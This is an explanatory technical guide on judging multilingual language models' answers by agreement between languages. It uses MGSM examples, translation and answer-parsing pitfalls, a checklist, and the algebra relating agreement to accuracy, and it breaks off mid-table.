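# Using agreement between languages to judge whether a language model's answers are correct

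## What agreement between languages is, and why it is used in place of an answer key

A multilingual language model usually answers questions better in some languages than in others. To measure how well it answers in Swahili, an evaluator would normally ask it a set of questions in Swahili and check its answers against an answer key, but often nobody has written one. A common substitute is to ask the model the same questions in a language it handles better, usually English, and check whether the answers match. If the two answers to a question match, the evaluator treats the Swahili answer as probably correct.

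The method requires only a second version of the questions, in another language. Its reliability depends on what mistakes the model makes, and especially on how often it makes the same mistake in both languages.

### One problem in two languages

Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. How many dollars does she make a day? *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (2025) reproduces the reference solution, which subtracts 3 and 4 from 16 and multiplies the remaining 9 eggs by $2 to get $18. *mR3* (2025), a paper on models that grade other models' answers, includes the Swahili version, which begins "Bata wa Janet hutaga mayai 16 kila siku" and has the same answer.

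Suppose a model answers this problem once in each language. It may be right in both, right in only one, wrong in both with different answers, or wrong in both with the same answer.

| Outcome | English answer | Swahili answer | Do they match? | Is the Swahili answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 18 | 18 | yes | yes |
| Only English right | 18 | 14 | no | no |
| Only Swahili right | 14 | 18 | no | yes |
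| Both wrong, different answers | 16 | 14 | no | no |
| Both wrong, same answer | 14 | 14 | yes | no |

The wrong numbers in the table come from a version of LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta, with about seven billion parameters. *Breaking Language Barriers in Multilingual Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) prints its replies. In Chinese, the model ended by multiplying four eggs by four dollars and answered 16. In Spanish, it correctly worked out that nine eggs were left, but then multiplied seven by two and answered 14. If it had made the Spanish mistake in Chinese too, both answers would have been 14, and an evaluator without the answer key, who can see only whether the answers match, would have rated them as highly as two correct answers of 18.

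The *target language* is the language whose answers the evaluator wants to judge, here Swahili. The *pivot language* is the language those answers are compared with. *Align to the Pivot* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a model's primary language, which is English in its experiments. A *gold label* is a known correct answer, and *accuracy* is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the gold label. *Answer agreement* can be measured without gold labels. It is the share of questions on which the final answers in the target and pivot languages are the same after *normalization*, which means rewriting them in one standard form so that "18" and "$18.00" count as equal.

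A *shared error* is a question on which both languages give the same wrong answer. A *rescue* is a question that the target language gets right and the pivot language gets wrong. Rescues are possible because the pivot, though normally the stronger language, is not stronger on every question. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026), a study of factual questions, gives an example in which reasoning in English led to an invented answer and reasoning through Japanese led to the right one.

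### How accuracy and agreement come apart

A model could answer the same ten questions in English and Swahili and score 60% in each language. If it is right on questions 1 to 6 in English and questions 5 to 10 in Swahili, both answers are right only on questions 5 and 6. On the other eight, one answer is right and the other is wrong, so agreement is 20%. If it is instead right on questions 1 to 6 in both languages and gives the same wrong answers in both to questions 7 to 10, accuracy is still 60% in each language, but agreement is 100%.

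*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) describes a model that scores 60% in each of two languages but fails on entirely different questions in each. It also describes a model that always gives the same incorrect answer in both languages, which has zero accuracy and the highest possible consistency. In a less contrived example, a model that chooses the same option for every question on a multiple-choice test also agrees with itself completely. The paper's own measure therefore adapts Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for agreement among human raters, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so that a model that always picks the same option scores zero.

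So an agreement rate does not translate into an accuracy without some further assumption about how often errors coincide.

### Why answer keys are scarce outside English

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) audited 51 public multilingual benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a set way of marking them. Of the languages these benchmarks cover, 36% appear in only one. An evaluator working on such a language may find, for example, a test of sentiment analysis but nothing on arithmetic or general knowledge. The world has some 7,000 languages, and the 36% figure leaves out those that none of the benchmarks cover.

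Spending on non-English benchmarks has not closed the gap with English. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reviewed non-English benchmarks from 148 countries, published between 2021 and 2024, and put the total investment at tens of millions of dollars. English was still overrepresented, and most of the content came from countries with well-resourced languages, such as China, India and Germany. English tests can be translated, but the same review found that translated benchmarks aligned less well with local human judgments (0.47) than benchmarks written for the local setting (0.68). *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) describes multilingual tests as too expensive to build and run frequently, and proposes another stand-in, the model's skill at translation. Multilingual training data for reasoning problems are also scarce.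 Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, note that multilingual reasoning data exist only for evaluation, while training data are largely in one language.

A correct translation of an arithmetic problem keeps its gold label, since Janet makes 18 dollars in every language. Someone who has translated a marked English test already has a key and does not need agreement. Agreement is useful for questions that nobody has marked in any language, such as those that users type in or that a teacher in Dar es Salaam writes from scratch. Some questions have no gold label even in principle, so agreement on them cannot be evidence of correctness. Resck and colleagues study everyday cultural questions on which the right answer is often subjective or undefined, and they value consistency there as a sign of robustness.

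### MGSM, the usual testing ground

Translated tests with an answer key are still useful for studying the proxy, because researchers can measure both agreement and accuracy on them. Most of the experiments use one such test, the Multilingual Grade School Math benchmark, or MGSM, which Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*. They took the first 250 problems from the test portion of GSM8K, an English collection of grade-school word problems, and paid professional translators to translate them into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The translators were native speakers with at least two years of experience, and they signed a declaration not to use machine translation. The agency had another translator check a random sample of the work, and compared the wording with the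 output of popular translation services.

Each problem, including the one about Janet's ducks, takes two to eight steps to solve. The answers are numbers, which Shi and colleagues kept in Arabic numerals in every language, so a short program can compare them. This makes agreement easier to measure on MGSM than on tasks with other kinds of answers, since two names for the same city, or two free-text explanations, are much harder to compare than two numbers.

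The gap between languages was large from the start. PaLM-540B, a Google model of 2022, solved 62.4% of the problems in English and 35.2% in Swahili when it reasoned in the language of the question. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Lai, Zhang and Nissim, 2025) reports results for more recent open models. Llama-3.1-8B solved 80.8% in English and 55.6% in Swahili, while Qwen-2.5-7B solved 91.6% in English and 16.4% in Swahili. Larger models do better, but still unevenly. Qwen-2.5-72B solved 93.2% in English and 66.0% in Swahili.

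Two cautions apply to any result on MGSM. First, *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* judged the benchmark saturated in February 2025, with OpenAI's o3-mini at 89.3% and GPT-4o-mini at 87.4%. It therefore does little to distinguish the strongest models of late 2026, and much of what researchers have learned from it about agreement concerns small open models. Second, *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that translation errors, along with differences in how evaluators extract the final answer, skew comparisons between languages. Such errors can cause disagreements that have nothing to do with the model.

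### Where the idea comes from

Researchers first inferred correctness from agreement within a single language. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model solve each problem many times, writing out its steps, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the solutions differed. They then took the most frequent final answer, a *majority vote*, which requires no answer key. In their example, a problem about Janet's ducks, two solutions reach $18 and outvote a third that contains a mistake. On GSM8K, PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single solution per question and 74.4% with a majority vote over forty.

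Voting relies on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree in their final answers more than incorrect ones do. A word problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so unrelated mistakes should lead to different answers. The assumption fails when one mistake is much more likely than the others, because the votes then concentrate on a single wrong number.

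*Cross-lingual Prompting* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended the vote across languages. The researchers left the question in its original language, asked GPT-3.5 to restate and solve it in several others, and took the answer that most attempts agreed on. Average accuracy on the ten non-English languages of MGSM was 70.6% when the model worked through English alone and 76.7% with the vote. The vote across languages also beat ordinary self-consistency by about 4.5 points, so the gain did not come only from making more attempts.

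Lai and colleagues varied the language of the question, which is closer to the check that an evaluator runs with a pivot. They say they treat an answer as more likely to be correct if it stays the same under such variation. They also tried reordering the worked examples in the prompt and rewording the question, and for every model they tested, answers were least stable when the language changed. The comparison is rough because they measured the effect of language on MGSM and the effects of the other two changes on GSM8K.

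Other researchers have studied agreement without using it as an answer key. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, asked whether a model states the same facts in every language. They count a wrong answer as consistent if it recurs across languages, and they show BLOOM-3b, a small open model, giving the same wrong completion in English, Spanish and Vietnamese. Their measure, RankC, doesn't use gold labels. It takes a question with about ten candidate answers and ranks the candidates by the probability the model gives them in each language. It then compares two languages by computing the overlap between their top choices, their top two, their top three, and so on down the list, and averages these overlaps with weights that fall off exponentially. With ten candidates, the match between the top choices carries about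 63% of the weight.

Across four sizes of BLOOM, average accuracy rose from about 21% to 26%, while average consistency, measured by RankC, rose by about two points. Qi and colleagues conclude that larger models have more factual knowledge but are not more consistent. This evidence is weak because all four models were wrong most of the time, but later work still measures consistency separately from accuracy. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) deliberately ignores whether predictions are true, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still uses RankC.

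Papers on this subject use similar terms for different things, so a reader has to check what each one measures. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) uses "cross-lingual consistency" for the overlap between the questions that a model gets right in one language and those it gets right in another. Computing this overlap requires gold labels, and shared errors don't count toward it. Qin and colleagues use "target language" for the language of the reasoning, not of the question. "Language consistency" often means that the model replies or reasons in the language of the question, and Zhao and colleagues apparently use it in this sense when they filter their training data. A model that answers the Swahili problem in English prose and arrives at 18 is not consistent in this sense, even though its final answer agrees with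 the English one.

Elhady and colleagues distinguish agreement across languages from *within-language agreement*, which is how often two answers sampled in the same language match. In 32 samples per question from Qwen-2.5 7B, answers matched more often within a language than across languages. Answers in the same language still did not always match, so some of the disagreement between English and Swahili is ordinary variation between samples.

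### Three uses that need different evidence

People use agreement to estimate a model's score on a whole test set, to judge individual answers or choose between them, and to train models. Evidence that it works for one of these purposes does not show that it works for the others. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in English and in Swahili. Both answers are right on 60 questions, only the English answer is right on 15, and only the Swahili answer is right on 10. On another 10, the model gives the same wrong answer in both languages, and on the last 5 it gives different wrong answers.

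Swahili accuracy and agreement are both 70%. They match because the ten shared errors happen to offset the ten rescues. An evaluator who uses agreement to estimate accuracy needs evidence that these two counts roughly balance for the model and language in question.

Someone who used the same agreement to accept or reject individual answers would fare worse. One in seven of the accepted answers would be wrong, and a third of the rejected ones would be right. The relevant measure for this use is the *precision of agreement*, the probability that an answer is correct given that the two languages agree on it. In this example it is 60 out of 70, or about 86%. A method that chooses among answers must also beat the policy of always taking the English answer, which would score 75%.

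When agreement is used as a training reward, the model learns to produce agreement. Zhao and colleagues give a reward of 1 when the target-language answer matches the pivot answer, 0.1 when it does not, and 0 when the format is wrong. Elhady and colleagues, in their main version, reward an answer according to how common it is across all the languages. Neither reward depends on a gold label, so a model could earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer in every language. A rise in agreement after such training is therefore not evidence of improvement, and researchers have to show higher accuracy on labelled questions that the model did not train on. Zhao and colleagues justify their reward by treating accuracy in the pivot language as an upper bound for the target language. But a model that reached this bound by copying its pivot answers would lose its rescues, the questions it had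 answered correctly in the target language but not in the pivot. If the model in the example copied its English answers perfectly, its Swahili score would rise from 70% to 75%, because it would correct 15 wrong answers but lose 10 right ones.

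## Preparing the questions, choosing the pivot and matching the answers

All three uses start by pairing questions and counting the pairs whose answers match. Faults in the preparation can change the agreement rate by ten points or more with the same model. Mistranslated questions and badly parsed answers usually lower agreement. Questions left in English by mistake and outputs with no readable answer can raise it. Faults that raise agreement are harder to notice because people are less likely to investigate a good result.

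### Step 1: put the same question in both languages

An evaluator who uses a ready-made multilingual test should check that its items correspond across languages. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, adapted five such tests to study how models use tools. One of them, the reading-comprehension test Belebele, stores its items in a different order in different languages, so pairing them by row number matched only 51% of the items. An agreement rate computed on those pairs would be far too low, and the program would run without an error message. Mukherjee and colleagues instead paired the items by passage and question number, which aligned all 900. They also had GPT-5 mini translate a test of their own, and 515 of the 2,200 translations were still in English. This fault would make the agreement rate too high, because a model that gets the English question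 twice will mostly agree with itself.

*Human translation* is the most expensive option, and it still needs checking. Professionals translated MGSM, yet *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, an audit by researchers at Google, found errors that change the answer. In one English problem a glass costs $5, "but every second glass costs only 60% of the price". The German version says that each additional glass costs 60%. Sixteen glasses cost $64 under the English rule and $50 under the German one, so a model that reads both versions correctly gives different answers, and the evaluator counts a disagreement that the translator caused. Another German question dropped the "not" from "How many girls are not in the girl scout?", and a third turned "5 less" into "5 times less". Some errors did no harm, as when a translator wrote Thursday for Tuesday and most models still interpreted the question as intended.

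Ambiguity in the original questions can also make answers differ between languages. In one problem, a man has sewn a quilt using one shirt from each vacation as a block. He has taken four vacations a year since he was 23 and is now 34. The answer is 44 or 48 blocks, depending on whether both the first and the last year count. A model can give 44 in one language and 48 in the other without misreading either version.

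To find the faults, the Google researchers picked the questions that most strong models got wrong in translation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate these again and checked whether models could then solve them. They also reworded 22 of the 250 English questions and replaced the program that extracts the final number from each reply (step 4 explains what was wrong with it). The table gives accuracy in percent on MGSM with each correction alone and with both.

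| Model and language | Original | New answer parsing only | Corrected questions only | Both | English, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, German | 93.6 | 93.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swahili | 81.2 | 81.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 97.2 |

GPT-5's gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, which is three questions out of 250. After both corrections, the best and worst languages differed by 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Swahili gap for the smaller Gemma 3 12B fell only from 13.2 points to 12.0. The method makes a small gap more likely for the strong models, because the researchers kept revising the problem questions until models could solve them. But the German mistranslations are obvious to anyone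 who reads them, and the parsing fault is unrelated to how the questions were chosen.

The audit relied on MGSM's answer key. Without one, an evaluator can look for questions on which several different models agree on one answer in German and another in English. The most likely explanation is that the two versions of the question differ. People can also read the questions themselves. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, had two reviewers check all 500 machine-translated Japanese problems in MATH-500, a harder mathematics test. They excluded 17, either because the translation had lost the code that draws a figure or because it changed the answer. The reviewers judged only whether a problem could be answered in Japanese, so the models' results did not influence which problems were kept.

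*Machine translation* costs far less than human translation, but the evidence on it is mixed. In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) took 25 multiple-choice questions from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, which have official human translations in 43 languages. They also translated the questions with Google Translate, then tested GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models on both versions at several levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5.1 averaged 89.5% on the human translations and 90.1% on the machine ones, and the Claude models averaged 92.3% and 92.8%. They conclude that good machine translation might often be adequate for tests of this kind.

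Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, give a reason to distrust such a result. They tested 25 open models on the same questions in English, in human translation and in translation by a language model. Each model had been fine-tuned to return a probability for every answer option. The models did better on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. On Belebele they averaged 98.8% in English, 97.7% on the language model's translations and 94.1% on human translations. For Tamil, they scored 15.3 points lower than in English on the human translation, but only 6.2 points lower on the language model's. Du and colleagues think that language models translate closer to the English wording than people do, which makes the questions easier for another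 model.

If that is right, equal scores on human and machine translations do not show that machine translation is harmless. Neither study measured agreement between languages, but questions that follow the English closely should raise it. An evaluator would then overestimate how well the model serves people who write their own questions in Tamil. The same doubt applies to *Recovered in Translation* (2026), which treats mid-sized models' higher scores on its improved automatic translations as further evidence of the translations' quality.

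Plain mistakes in machine translation push scores the other way. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied tests that the translation service DeepL had translated into European languages. In one Danish question "shorter distance" had become "shorter time", and in a Slovenian one feet had become metres, which spoils the calculation. Among questions that models solved in English, accuracy on the translated versions was 6 to 11 points lower when the translation contained an error. In an agreement check, the English answer to these questions is right but the target-language answer seems wrong.

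Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. Of the passages that professional linguists had marked as wrong, GPT-5.2 found 44% and xCOMET-XXL, a program that assesses translations, found 32%. For *Where's Waldo?*, a study of questions about Wikipedia articles, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept a pair of questions only if xCOMET scored the translation at 80 or more. The evidence from Thellmann and colleagues suggests that such a filter is a useful first pass, but that a speaker of the language should still read a sample. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), which examines tests of Icelandic, objects to unverified machine translation in smaller languages for the same reason. It adds that science questions written for American schoolchildren may not suit Icelandic children, even if the translation is perfect.

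*Translation by the tested model* needs no other tool and covers every language the model can write. *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) uses it to produce several language versions of each item for a model to judge. A separate translation system is safer for checking correctness, because if the tested model misreads a question while translating it, the misreading goes into both answers and they agree.

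In most of this research, the questions are translated from English. An evaluator with real questions from Swahili speakers would instead translate them into English and test the model on the original Swahili. Any translation error would then be in the English pivot questions, where it still lowers agreement but does not affect the Swahili answers under test.

### Step 2: choose the pivot

English is the usual pivot. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025), a study of factual questions, uses it because it is central to many multilingual models. English makes up 89.7% of the training data for LLaMA 2, one of the two models studied. It is an easy choice for small open models because they perform much better in English than in other languages.

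English may not be the best language for strong models. It did not score highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the corrected MGSM. On the PISA questions, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort scored 96.8% in English and 100% in German. With reasoning switched off, it scored 76.8% in English and 84.8% in Dutch, Hungarian and Russian. These differences are too small to base a choice on, because there are only 25 questions, each worth four points, and the top language out of 43 will lead partly by luck. An evaluator who wants to use the model's best language should pick it on one labelled test and confirm its lead on another. If the lead disappears, English is an equally good choice and easier to check.

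A good pivot needs to be independent as well as accurate, because an answer in another language is a useful check only so far as the model reached it by a different route. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models wrote their reasoning almost entirely in English even when the task was in Hindi or Tamil. When instructed to reason in the language of the task, Gemma 3 27B did so in under 1% of cases and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, in under 0.1%. Sapenov and Savelka, one of whom reads Kazakh and Russian, saw Claude work through Kazakh questions partly in Russian. A Russian pivot would then be a weaker check on the Kazakh answer than its accuracy suggests. Where a model's reasoning is visible, reading a few dozen replies shows which language it works in.

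*Several pivots* take more work than one but help to locate faults. If the German answer to a question differs from the English, French and Japanese answers, and those three agree, the German version should be checked. If instead the English answer is the only one that differs, the original wording or the English answer may be wrong. One can also trust an answer only when more than one pivot supports it, a rule that Zhou and colleagues tried when choosing among a model's answers. With several pivots, every language version of a question must correspond to every other. Some collections pair each language only with English, so the Hindi and Bengali items on the same row are unrelated sentences. These collections can be used with an English pivot, but using them with several pivots produces invalid comparisons without any warning.

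### Step 3: sample several answers in each language

To find out how much of the disagreement between the Swahili and English answers is ordinary variation between samples, the evaluator has to draw at least two answers per question in each language and record how often answers agree within each language as well as across the two.

Mukherjee and colleagues recorded the sequence of tools a model called, such as search, translation or a calculator, and scored the similarity of two sequences from 0 to 1. They ran every task twice in every language, changing only the random seed. The within-language measure compares the two runs in one language. The cross-language measure compares the first run in one language with the second run in another. Both measures compare two separate runs, so they differ only in whether the language changes. The researchers divided the cross-language figure by the within-language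 one.

At a temperature of 0.5, which allows some randomness in word choice, the four larger models that followed the required format had an average consistency of 0.70 within a language and 0.60 across languages. At temperature zero, where the model always takes the likeliest next word, the averages were 0.84 and 0.61. So removing the randomness made the models much more consistent within a language but hardly more consistent across languages. The difference between the two measures more than doubled, and ranking the models by it gave nearly opposite orders at the two temperatures. The ratio of across-language to within-language consistency was steadier at temperature zero, at 71% to 73% for all four models. These figures describe tool use and do not apply to final answers, but the same design can be used for both. Two runs in the same language are still needed at temperature zero, because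 Qwen3-235B's consistency between runs was only 0.68 even there.

For final answers, the ceiling on cross-language agreement depends on both languages. Suppose that on one question the model always answers 18 in English. In Swahili it answers 18 with probability 0.6 and gives each of four wrong numbers with probability 0.1. Two Swahili answers match with probability 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40, while a Swahili and an English answer match with probability 0.60. Agreement between the two languages is higher than agreement within Swahili because the English answer never varies.

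The bound that always holds uses the geometric mean. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of a given answer in the target and pivot languages, within-language agreement is the sum of *p*² over all answers in the target language and the sum of *q*² in the pivot. Cross-language agreement is the sum of *pq*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

cross-language agreement ≤ √(target within-language agreement × pivot within-language agreement).

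In the example, the ceiling is √(0.40 × 1) ≈ 0.63, just above the 0.60 observed. The same limit holds for averages over a whole test. If Swahili answers match each other 70% of the time and English answers 90%, the ceiling is about 79%. A measured agreement of 70% between the two languages is then 88% of the ceiling, and at least 21 of the 30 points of disagreement would occur regardless of any effect of language.

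With five samples per language, there are ten pairs within each language and 25 between any two languages. No answer should be paired with itself, since it would always match and raise the ceiling. The prompt, temperature and length limit must also be the same in every run. When Mukherjee and colleagues reused older runs with a different length limit, their estimate of the difference between the two measures, adjusted for sequence length, fell from 0.086 to 0.063.

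Even outputs for unrelated tasks or questions agree to some extent. In the same study, tool sequences from unrelated tasks had an average similarity of about 0.56, and about 0.95 on the test with the shortest sequences. Comparing each Swahili answer with the English answer to a different, randomly chosen question gives the equivalent baseline for answers. Numerical answers will rarely match, but on a test with four options about a quarter will, and more if the model picks one letter more often than the others.

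### Step 4: decide whether two answers match

*Numbers* can be misread when a program extracts them from replies, as the French and Bengali rows in the table show. The original MGSM program looked for a set word such as "Answer" in the reply and took the last number after it. It deleted all commas and treated every full stop as a decimal point. French replies often use these marks the other way round, so 2.000, meaning two thousand, came out as 2, and a price of 18,00 would come out as 1800. Bengali replies caused problems because the Gemma models often wrote their answers in Bengali numerals. The new program converts those numerals and drops two zeros after a comma or full stop. This works because every MGSM answer is a whole number, and the program's makers warn that other tasks will need other rules.

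Zhou and colleagues measured how much such failures vary between languages. They took 80 MGSM problems in English, Japanese and Chinese and drew eight answers to each from each of three small open models. They marked the answers by exact match, which accepts only a string identical to the key, and then again after normalization. Of the Qwen3-8B answers that were correct after normalization, exact match had rejected 64.2% in Japanese, 12.2% in English and 7.3% in Chinese. Of the 308 correct Japanese answers it rejected, 307 had angle brackets around the number, as in <18>. An evaluator who compared those strings with the English answers would have concluded that the model was weak in Japanese, although 75% of its Japanese answers were correct.

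The worst-affected language depended on the model. For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B it was English, where exact matching rejected about 34% of correct answers, mostly because of formatting marks around the number. If English were the pivot, these errors would lower agreement with every target language. Testing exact matching on a prepared list of answer formats did not reveal the problem, because it failed equally often in all three languages. The differences came from how the models wrote their answers, so the evaluator has to check real outputs from the model under test.

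The simplest remedy is to ask the model to answer with only a number. With such a prompt, on another 20 problems, Qwen3-8B's rejection rates differed by only 1.8 points between languages, down from 56.9. Its accuracy still differed by 21 points, so the format had hidden correct answers but had not caused the wrong ones. Normalization should handle any remaining currency signs, percentages, full-width digits, and characters such as 万, which multiplies the number before it by 10,000.

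Too much normalization produces false matches. A program that keeps only digits reads 5 and −5 as the same answer, and 1.5万 as 15. Missing answers can also produce false matches. The original MGSM program returns an empty string when it finds no answer. This is harmless when marking against a key, because an empty string never equals the correct answer, but a check of agreement counts two empty strings as a match. In the tool-use study, GPT-OSS-120B produced nothing readable in 76.4% of runs but had the two highest raw similarity scores, because pairs of empty sequences counted as perfect matches. With two worked examples in the prompt, its measured accuracy rose 26-fold, while its accuracy on readable outputs barely changed. Mukherjee and colleagues drop any pair with an empty answer, report how often this happens, and advise against ranking a model that fails in more than about 20% of runs.

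*Option letters* avoid most of these problems if the options stay in the same order in every language. Converting the letters to one alphabet still helps, because a Cyrillic А and a Latin A are encoded as different characters. However, wrong answers are more likely to match by chance. If a model guesses at random among three wrong options in each of two languages, its wrong answers will match a third of the time. Du and colleagues turned MGSM's numerical answers into four options, which makes answers easier to compare but a match less informative.

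*Names and short phrases* need to be compared in full. Earlier studies often checked only the first token, the first fragment of text that the model produces. Wang, Adel and colleagues asked BLOOM in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, and it answered South America. The correct answer, Antarctica, begins with the same token in Chinese, so checking only the first token would have counted the wrong answer as correct. They also left out questions with several right answers, such as which country borders Germany, because a model could answer France in English and Poland in Swahili and be right both times. To compare names across languages, the evaluator needs a list of equivalents, so that Ottawa matches its Chinese name.

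*Longer free text* usually requires a person or another model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Ki and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to compare each answer with a reference in the same language. They avoided comparing answers directly across languages because they considered such judgments less reliable, citing Fu and Lu.

Fu and Lu show that one judge can give different verdicts on the same content in different languages. On a test of story endings, GPT-4.1 judged 94.6% of the proposed answers correctly, but the consistency of its verdicts across languages, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was only 0.29. The earlier *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave judges only correct answers, in parallel versions in different languages. Its five judges had a mean kappa of about 0.3 over 25 languages, according to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026).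 This figure may make the judges look worse than they are, because kappa can be low even when most verdicts agree, if nearly all of them are "correct". Yin (2026) used a plainer measure in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, asking four judges which of two responses was better. The judges reversed 10.7% to 14.4% of the preferences they had given in English when the comparison was in Chinese or a mixture of Chinese and English.

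These experiments all test a judge on one item at a time in different languages. They don't test whether it can tell that a Swahili answer and an English answer mean the same thing, so they support the caution of Ki and colleagues only indirectly. The solution of giving the judge a reference in each language also requires an answer key, because those references are gold labels. The nearest substitute is to translate the Swahili answer into English with a separate system and have the judge compare the two English texts. The judge then works in its strongest language, but the translation may introduce errors.

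Either way, the judge needs to be tested in the language concerned. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes research that relied on a model judge for Arabic when earlier work had validated the method only in English. Two sets of answer pairs can test the judge without an answer key. The first pairs an English answer with its translation into Swahili, which should match. The second pairs answers to unrelated questions, which should not. A judge that misses matches in the first set will make measured agreement too low, and one that finds matches in the second will make it too high.

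### Checklist

1. Pair questions by an identifier, never by row number, and confirm that each is in the language it should be in.
2. Have a speaker of the target language read a sample of the translations, including questions on which several models disagree with the pivot in the same way.
3. Use English as the pivot unless another language has a lead that holds up on a second labelled test.
4. Draw at least two answers per question in each language, with the same settings, and report within-language agreement for both.
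5. Ask for the final answer in a fixed, plain format.
6. Read 50 raw outputs per language next to the extracted answers before computing anything.
7. Drop pairs with a missing answer and report how many there were in each language.
8. If a model compares the answers, test it on pairs that should match and pairs that should not.

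## From an agreement rate to an estimate of accuracy

Suppose a model's Swahili and English answers agree on 70% of a carefully prepared set of questions. Swahili accuracy may also be 70%, but it could be much lower or higher. The difference between the agreement rate and Swahili accuracy depends on the numbers of rescues and shared errors, which nobody can count without gold labels.

### What an agreement rate counts

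If each question has exactly one right answer, every question falls into one of five groups. Each letter stands for one group's share of the test questions, so the letters add up to 1.

| | Pivot answer right | Pivot answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target answer right | *B*: both right | *R*: rescue |
| Target answer wrong | *P*: only the pivot right | *S*: shared error, or *D*: different wrong answers |

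The two answers match in groups *B* and *S* and differ in the other three. This gives

- target accuracy = *B* + *R*
- pivot accuracy = *B* + *P*
- answer agreement = *B* + *S*

and, subtracting agreement from target accuracy,

target accuracy − agreement = *R* − *S*.

Agreement therefore equals target accuracy only when rescues and shared errors are equally common. If 10% of questions are shared errors and 3% are rescues, agreement is seven percentage points higher than target accuracy.

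Rescues and shared errors both come from questions that the pivot gets wrong, so a strong pivot limits how far agreement can differ from accuracy. If English is right on 97% of the questions, agreement can differ from Swahili accuracy by at most three points. If English is right on 80%, the difference can reach 20 points, and an agreement rate of 70% fits any Swahili accuracy from 50% to 90%. An evaluator without labels doesn't know the English accuracy on these questions either, but may be able to estimate it roughly from a similar test with an answer key.

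Agreement is also the same whichever language is being tested. By the same subtraction, pivot accuracy minus agreement is *P* − *S*. If the model is more accurate in English than in Swahili, the agreement rate between them cannot equal both accuracies.

### Two worlds with the same agreement rate

The table describes two imaginary tests of 100 questions each. The first five rows are the groups, and the rest follow from them.

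| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 40 |
| Shared errors | 5 | 30 |
| Rescues | 3 | 3 |
| Only the pivot right | 15 | 15 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 12 | 12 |
| **Agreement** | 70% | 70% |
| **Target accuracy** | 68% | 43% |
| **Pivot accuracy** | 80% | 55% |
| **Precision of agreement** | 93% | 57% |

An evaluator without labels sees 70 matches and 30 mismatches in both worlds. The agreement rate overestimates target accuracy by only two points in World A but by 27 points in World B. A longer test would measure the agreement rate more precisely but would not show which world the evaluator is in.

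Checking the disagreements would not help either, although they are the natural place to look for mistakes. In both World A and World B, a Swahili speaker who marked all 30 mismatched pairs would find 3 rescues, 15 questions that only English got right and 12 that both got wrong. The worlds differ only in the questions on which the languages agree, so some of those need gold labels, as a later section explains.

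### The precision of agreement

Someone who wants to accept or reject individual answers needs the precision of agreement, *B* / (*B* + *S*). Bayes' rule expresses it in terms of how good the pivot is and how often the target language matches it. Let *p* be the pivot's accuracy, *r* the probability that the languages agree when the pivot is right, and *w* the probability that they agree when it is wrong. Agreement with a right pivot answer means that both are right, so *B* = *pr*. Agreement with a wrong one is a shared error, so *S* = (1 − *p*)*w*. Then

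precision of agreement = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

Suppose the languages agree on 90% of the questions that the pivot gets right and on 25% of those it gets wrong. The next section reports the rates researchers have measured.

| Pivot accuracy | Both right | Shared errors | Agreement | Precision of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 5% | 77% | 94% |
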